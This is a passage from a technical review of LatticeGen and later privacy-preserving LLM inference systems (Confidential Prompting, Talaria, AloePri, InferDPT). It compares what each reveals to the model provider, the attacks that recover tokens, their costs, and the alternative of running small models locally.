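The averages don't show that RBS can recover long unbroken stretches of the true text, as it did with the aliens story. The authors generated this story with mixing noise at N = 2 and G = 4, then printed both texts that RBS recovered. The second text opens with the first 19 words of the true story, from "I can see them" to the aliens watching over us, and then moves into decoys. The first text opens its story with decoys, switches to the true one at "Why have you come?" and has the remaining 26 words from there without a gap.

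The better candidate contains 58% of the story's words. That is below the average max-true-ratio of either model at N = 2, so on this measure the noise hid more than usual. Zhang and colleagues take the example to show that around half of the story's meaning stays hidden. That is a fair description of each candidate alone, but the server has both, and together they contain the entire story in order, with one switch between candidates.

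The server would still need to find the changeover, which isn't trivial because the decoys just before it are also about aliens. In those decoys, the aliens have come in peace and are not hostile, which leads naturally into the question of why they came. A reader of the two texts could reasonably hesitate between the real opening and the decoy one.

The prompt is broken into more pieces because the client used a higher mix-ratio for it, but parts are easy to read. One candidate has a run of roughly 20 words on the lottery of the entire human race that selects the person. The other has the phrases about pleading humanity's case and about your name being picked.

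Long runs like these follow from the low mix-ratios. At 0.05, the client branches off the true text about three times in 60 tokens, and at 0.1 about six times. If the server could locate every switch between the candidates, it would have two options for each stretch of text between switches. Three switches make four stretches and 2^4 = 16 possible texts, and six make 128. The attacker's path can also jump back to the true text between branches, which adds switches, but even twelve would leave 8,192 possible texts, out of the 2^60 paths in the full lattice. The LatticeGen experiments did not test how reliably a person or a language model could find the switches.

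## What later systems for private generation show

Users can't adopt LatticeGen on their own. The provider has to host special models for it and accept weaker defences against misuse. Zhang and colleagues still thought a protocol was necessary, because providers' policies on using and keeping data gave users far too little protection.

A policy can limit how long a provider stores a conversation, but the provider still handles readable text while the model runs. Some employers would not accept that, and *Confidential Prompting* (Li, Gim and Zhong, 2024) cites JPMorgan and Apple among the companies that restricted their staff's use of ChatGPT in 2023.

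Cloud companies already sell a hardware safeguard called a confidential virtual machine, or enclave, which is a sealed-off part of a server. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it, and users can check remotely which software runs inside before they send any secrets. According to Li and colleagues, most commercial services of this kind, including those on Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services, run one copy of the model in an enclave that all users share. This protects users from the company that owns the machines, but they still have to trust the company that supplies the model, because its software reads their prompts.

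Like LatticeGen, three later systems try to keep text from the model's provider. *Confidential Prompting* describes a system built by Li and colleagues at Yale. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Talaria, from Peking University and Tencent. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AloePri, from ByteDance and Nanjing University.

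| | What the provider receives | Effect on answers | What the user must trust | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatticeGen | N tokens per position, one of them true | Lower quality | The client program | Almost 5 times slower at N = 2, G = 4 |
| Confidential Prompting | The answer in plain form, among answers to decoy prompts | None | The enclave and its software | 5 times faster than one model copy per user, but slower than no protection |
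| Talaria | Masked numbers | None | The enclave and its software | About half the enclave memory of a full model copy |
| AloePri | Disguised tokens | Usually slightly less accurate | The user's own software and the strength of the disguise | Almost no slowdown once the model is prepared |

### Confidential Prompting hides the question but not the answer

The Yale system divides up attention, the operation by which a language model uses earlier text. For each token it has processed, the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To process a new token, it computes a query, compares it with every stored key, and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys closely match the query. It repeats this in every layer.

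Li and colleagues keep the prompt's keys and values in a private process inside the enclave, one for each user. The provider's process holds those of the answer. For each new token, it sends the query to the private process, which returns the average over the prompt. The provider's process then combines this with its own average over the answer:

```
A = ( g_prompt × A_prompt + g_answer × A_answer ) / ( g_prompt + g_answer )
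```

Each g measures how strongly that part of the text matches the query. If g is 3 for the prompt and 1 for the answer, the prompt's average counts for three quarters of the result. The formula is exact, so the model writes what it would have written without protection, whereas a LatticeGen model works from a history that mixes the real tokens with noise tokens.

The private process samples each new token, much as the LatticeGen client does, but sends it to the provider in plain form. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not protect answers. In LatticeGen's restaurant example, their system would hide the request but reveal the restaurant.

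A provider might also try to work out the prompt from the answer. Li and colleagues rely on other researchers' tests, in which such attacks did poorly on real-world prompts, but add decoy prompts in case better attacks appear. To make the decoys, software marks sensitive details such as names and dates, and a language model finds replacements that are about as probable in the same context. The system then answers every version, and only the user and the private process can identify the real one.

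Li and colleagues note that this resembles LatticeGen, which they class as obfuscation by noise tokens. LatticeGen makes its decoys more probable than the true text, which gives an informed server a pattern to look for, while the Yale system makes its decoys as probable as the true text. But the Yale provider always has the entire true answer among its candidates, so the max-true-ratio would be 1. Li and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper co-written by Mireshghallah on generating example prompts under differential privacy, and object that such methods suit only particular tasks and change the output.

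For a provider that somehow reconstructs all the prompts, Li and colleagues prove a limit on its chance of picking the real one:

```
chance ≤ 1 / ( 1 + λ × e^-(ε + 2δ) )
```

Here λ is the number of decoys, ε is the largest difference in log probability allowed between a decoy and the real prompt, and δ is the largest error in the language model's estimate of how probable a text is. With seven decoys, ε = 0.1 and a perfect language model (δ = 0), the limit is 13.6%, barely above the 12.5% for a blind guess. If δ is 1, the limit rises to 54%.

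Nobody can measure δ, because the true probabilities of texts are unknown. Li and colleagues expect it to be near zero for simple details such as a city or an age, and larger for specialist terms. The proof also assumes that the provider judges prompts only by how probable they are in general. A provider that had the user's billing address could pick the prompt with the right city. Li and colleagues concede that a well-informed attacker may defeat the decoys.

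The system easily found enough decoys for common details. At ε = 0.1, it found about 360 alternatives for a date and 52 for an age.

Li and colleagues compared the system's speed with that of an enclave that holds a separate model copy for each user. A 13-billion-parameter model takes about 26 GB, so an 80 GB graphics processor can hold only three copies. Sharing one model cut the delay to about a fifth. With eight users, seven decoys added about 8% to generation time and fifteen added 15–20%. These decoys require much less computation than LatticeGen's because each one adds a single text to process, whereas a lattice with four-token tails requires at least 16 predictions per step.

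### Talaria hides both, but its mask has gaps

Talaria keeps the prompt, the answer, the attention step and the choice of tokens inside the enclave. It masks the private numbers and sends the provider's processor only the multiplications by the model's weights, which make up most of the computation. Suppose the private number is 5 and the weight is 3. The enclave adds a random 100 and sends 105, the processor returns 315, and the enclave subtracts 3 × 100 to get 15.

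The enclave must compute what to subtract without access to the provider's weights. So before generation starts, the provider multiplies a fixed set of mask patterns by its weights and gives the results to the enclave. For each token, the enclave mixes the patterns in secret random proportions, then mixes the provider's results in the same proportions to get the amount to subtract.

Huang and colleagues report that their strongest attack on Talaria recovered 1.34% of prompt tokens and 1.25% of answer tokens on average, compared with more than 97% of each without protection. Talaria's output was identical to the ordinary model's when both used the same random seed. For an 8-billion-parameter model and a 256-token input, the enclave needed 8.3 GB of memory, compared with 16.2 GB with a full copy of the model. Talaria was faster than the Yale system with fifteen decoys.

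The protection is weaker than these recovery rates suggest. The number of patterns must be smaller than the number of dimensions in the model's internal data, or the enclave could calculate the weights. The masks therefore leave some dimensions uncovered, and the provider can isolate those dimensions because it knows the patterns. In the default setting, half the dimensions are uncovered.

Huang and colleagues acknowledged this gap and ran their attack on the uncovered part alone. It recovered 1.24% of tokens from one set of prompts, and just 6.35% even when the masks covered only 1% of the dimensions. That is surprisingly low for almost entirely unmasked data, and a simple lookup should do better. In the first layer, the numbers sent out for a token depend only on that token, so the provider could compute the uncovered part for every token in the vocabulary and look for a match. The paper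 reports no such test, so its recovery rates, like LatticeGen's, are a minimum for what the provider could learn.

In an earlier version of their paper, Huang and colleagues called Talaria the first work to protect both prompts and responses in cloud-based generation. LatticeGen had pursued that aim since 2023, and its paper had claimed to be the first to consider privacy during generation. The conference version of the Talaria paper makes a narrower claim, that Talaria is the first design to split the work between an enclave and the cloud while protecting prompts, responses and the provider's model. LatticeGen doesn't contradict this claim because it uses no enclave. The conference version does not cite LatticeGen.

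### AloePri disguises the model along with the text

AloePri hides prompts and answers from the server without an enclave. The client takes a copy of the model and assigns every token in its vocabulary a secret substitute, so that "Paris" might always become "violin". The client then rearranges the model's weights to match, adds noise and further secret transformations to hide the substitution, and uploads the altered model to the server. From then on, the client sends prompts in substitute tokens and translates the answers back. AloePri needs only one exchange with the server per answer, while LatticeGen needs one per token.

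Lin and colleagues measured an accuracy loss of 0–3.5% on DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a model with 671 billion parameters. The model slowed only slightly, from 19.1 to 19.6 milliseconds per token. Some smaller models lost more accuracy, with one version of Qwen3 dropping from 89.6% to 82.2% on a test of everyday physical reasoning.

Privacy also varied by model. An attack that compares the original weights with the altered ones recovered 4.8% of tokens for DeepSeek but 25% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. It recovered less than 3% of personal details, such as names and phone numbers, on every model tested.

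Each token always has the same substitute, so a server can also count how often the substitutes occur, as people do to break simple ciphers. When Lin and colleagues gave an attacker text from the same medical dataset as the user's, the attacker's top 100 guesses included the right token 16.5% of the time, and the texts it reconstructed were mostly meaningless.

*When Shuffling Fails* (2026) gives some reason for caution about disguises of this type. It describes an attack that recovers tokens from KV-Cloak, which also hides a model's data by shuffling and secret transformations. KV-Cloak's designers cited the huge number of possible orderings as a barrier to guessing, but that number alone offers little protection, as with the number of paths through a lattice. The attack targets KV-Cloak specifically, so AloePri would need its own test.

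AloePri also requires the client to have the model's weights, which rules out models that providers keep secret. Lin and colleagues suggested ways around this but did not build them. Preparing DeepSeek took about eight hours, and each user with a separate secret needs a separate copy of the model on the server. The speed measurements don't account for hosting those copies.

### Which methods are ready for use

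In *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice*, Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field by the strict standard that only the client can read the prompt and the answer. LatticeGen doesn't meet this standard, since a server can recover much of both. The researchers conclude that enclaves are the option that works at scale today. They expect designs that combine enclaves with cryptography to come next, and see fully homomorphic encryption as the long-term goal.

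Two of the survey's five authors work for Prem AI, a company with an interest in the subject. In its blog post about the survey, *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference*, the company says it had spent 18 months working on the problem. But figures that Lin and colleagues collected from other research support the same ranking. One enclave system reduced throughput by less than 20%, while a cryptographic system took about eight minutes per token with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 60-token answer would take eight hours. Lin and colleagues also note that many data centres still use older chips without enclaves, so they designed AloePri to run without enclaves.

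### The alternative of a model on the user's own device

A user could also avoid the provider by running a smaller model at home, which reveals nothing to a server. Zhang and colleagues did not compare LatticeGen with this option. They could easily have done so by fine-tuning one of Meta's OPT models smaller than the 1.3-billion-parameter one they used, on the same stories. If its perplexity had been below LatticeGen's 34.1, a user would have got better text with no leakage. The OPT and Llama 2 results can't replace this test because different models scored them.

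Small models have become much better since then. To measure AloePri's effect on accuracy, Lin and colleagues first tested several models without any protection:

| Model | Parameters | General knowledge (MMLU) | Programming (HumanEval) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 65.9 | 55.5 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 87.6 | 94.5 | 86.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 671 billion | 91.7 | 94.5 | 86.7 |

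The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 nearly matches DeepSeek, a model 48 times its size. With its weights compressed to 4 bits each, Qwen3 would take up about 7 GB, which fits on many laptops, although compression can lower quality. The table probably understates DeepSeek's lead, because DeepSeek ran with its step-by-step reasoning turned off and because tests on which several models score around 90% can't show much difference between them. None of the three tests measures story writing.

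LatticeGen is worth using only if the large model, despite the quality lost to the lattice, still writes better than the best model the user can run at home. As small models improve, fewer tasks will meet that condition.

Some systems combine a local model with a remote one. *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* (2024) describes InferDPT, which randomly alters the prompt before sending it to the server. A model on the user's device then writes the final text from the original prompt and the server's reply, so the server never receives the finished version. The altered prompt is the weak point. When Lin and colleagues tested InferDPT's method of replacing words, 57% of the prompt's tokens remained readable, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 82% to 38%.
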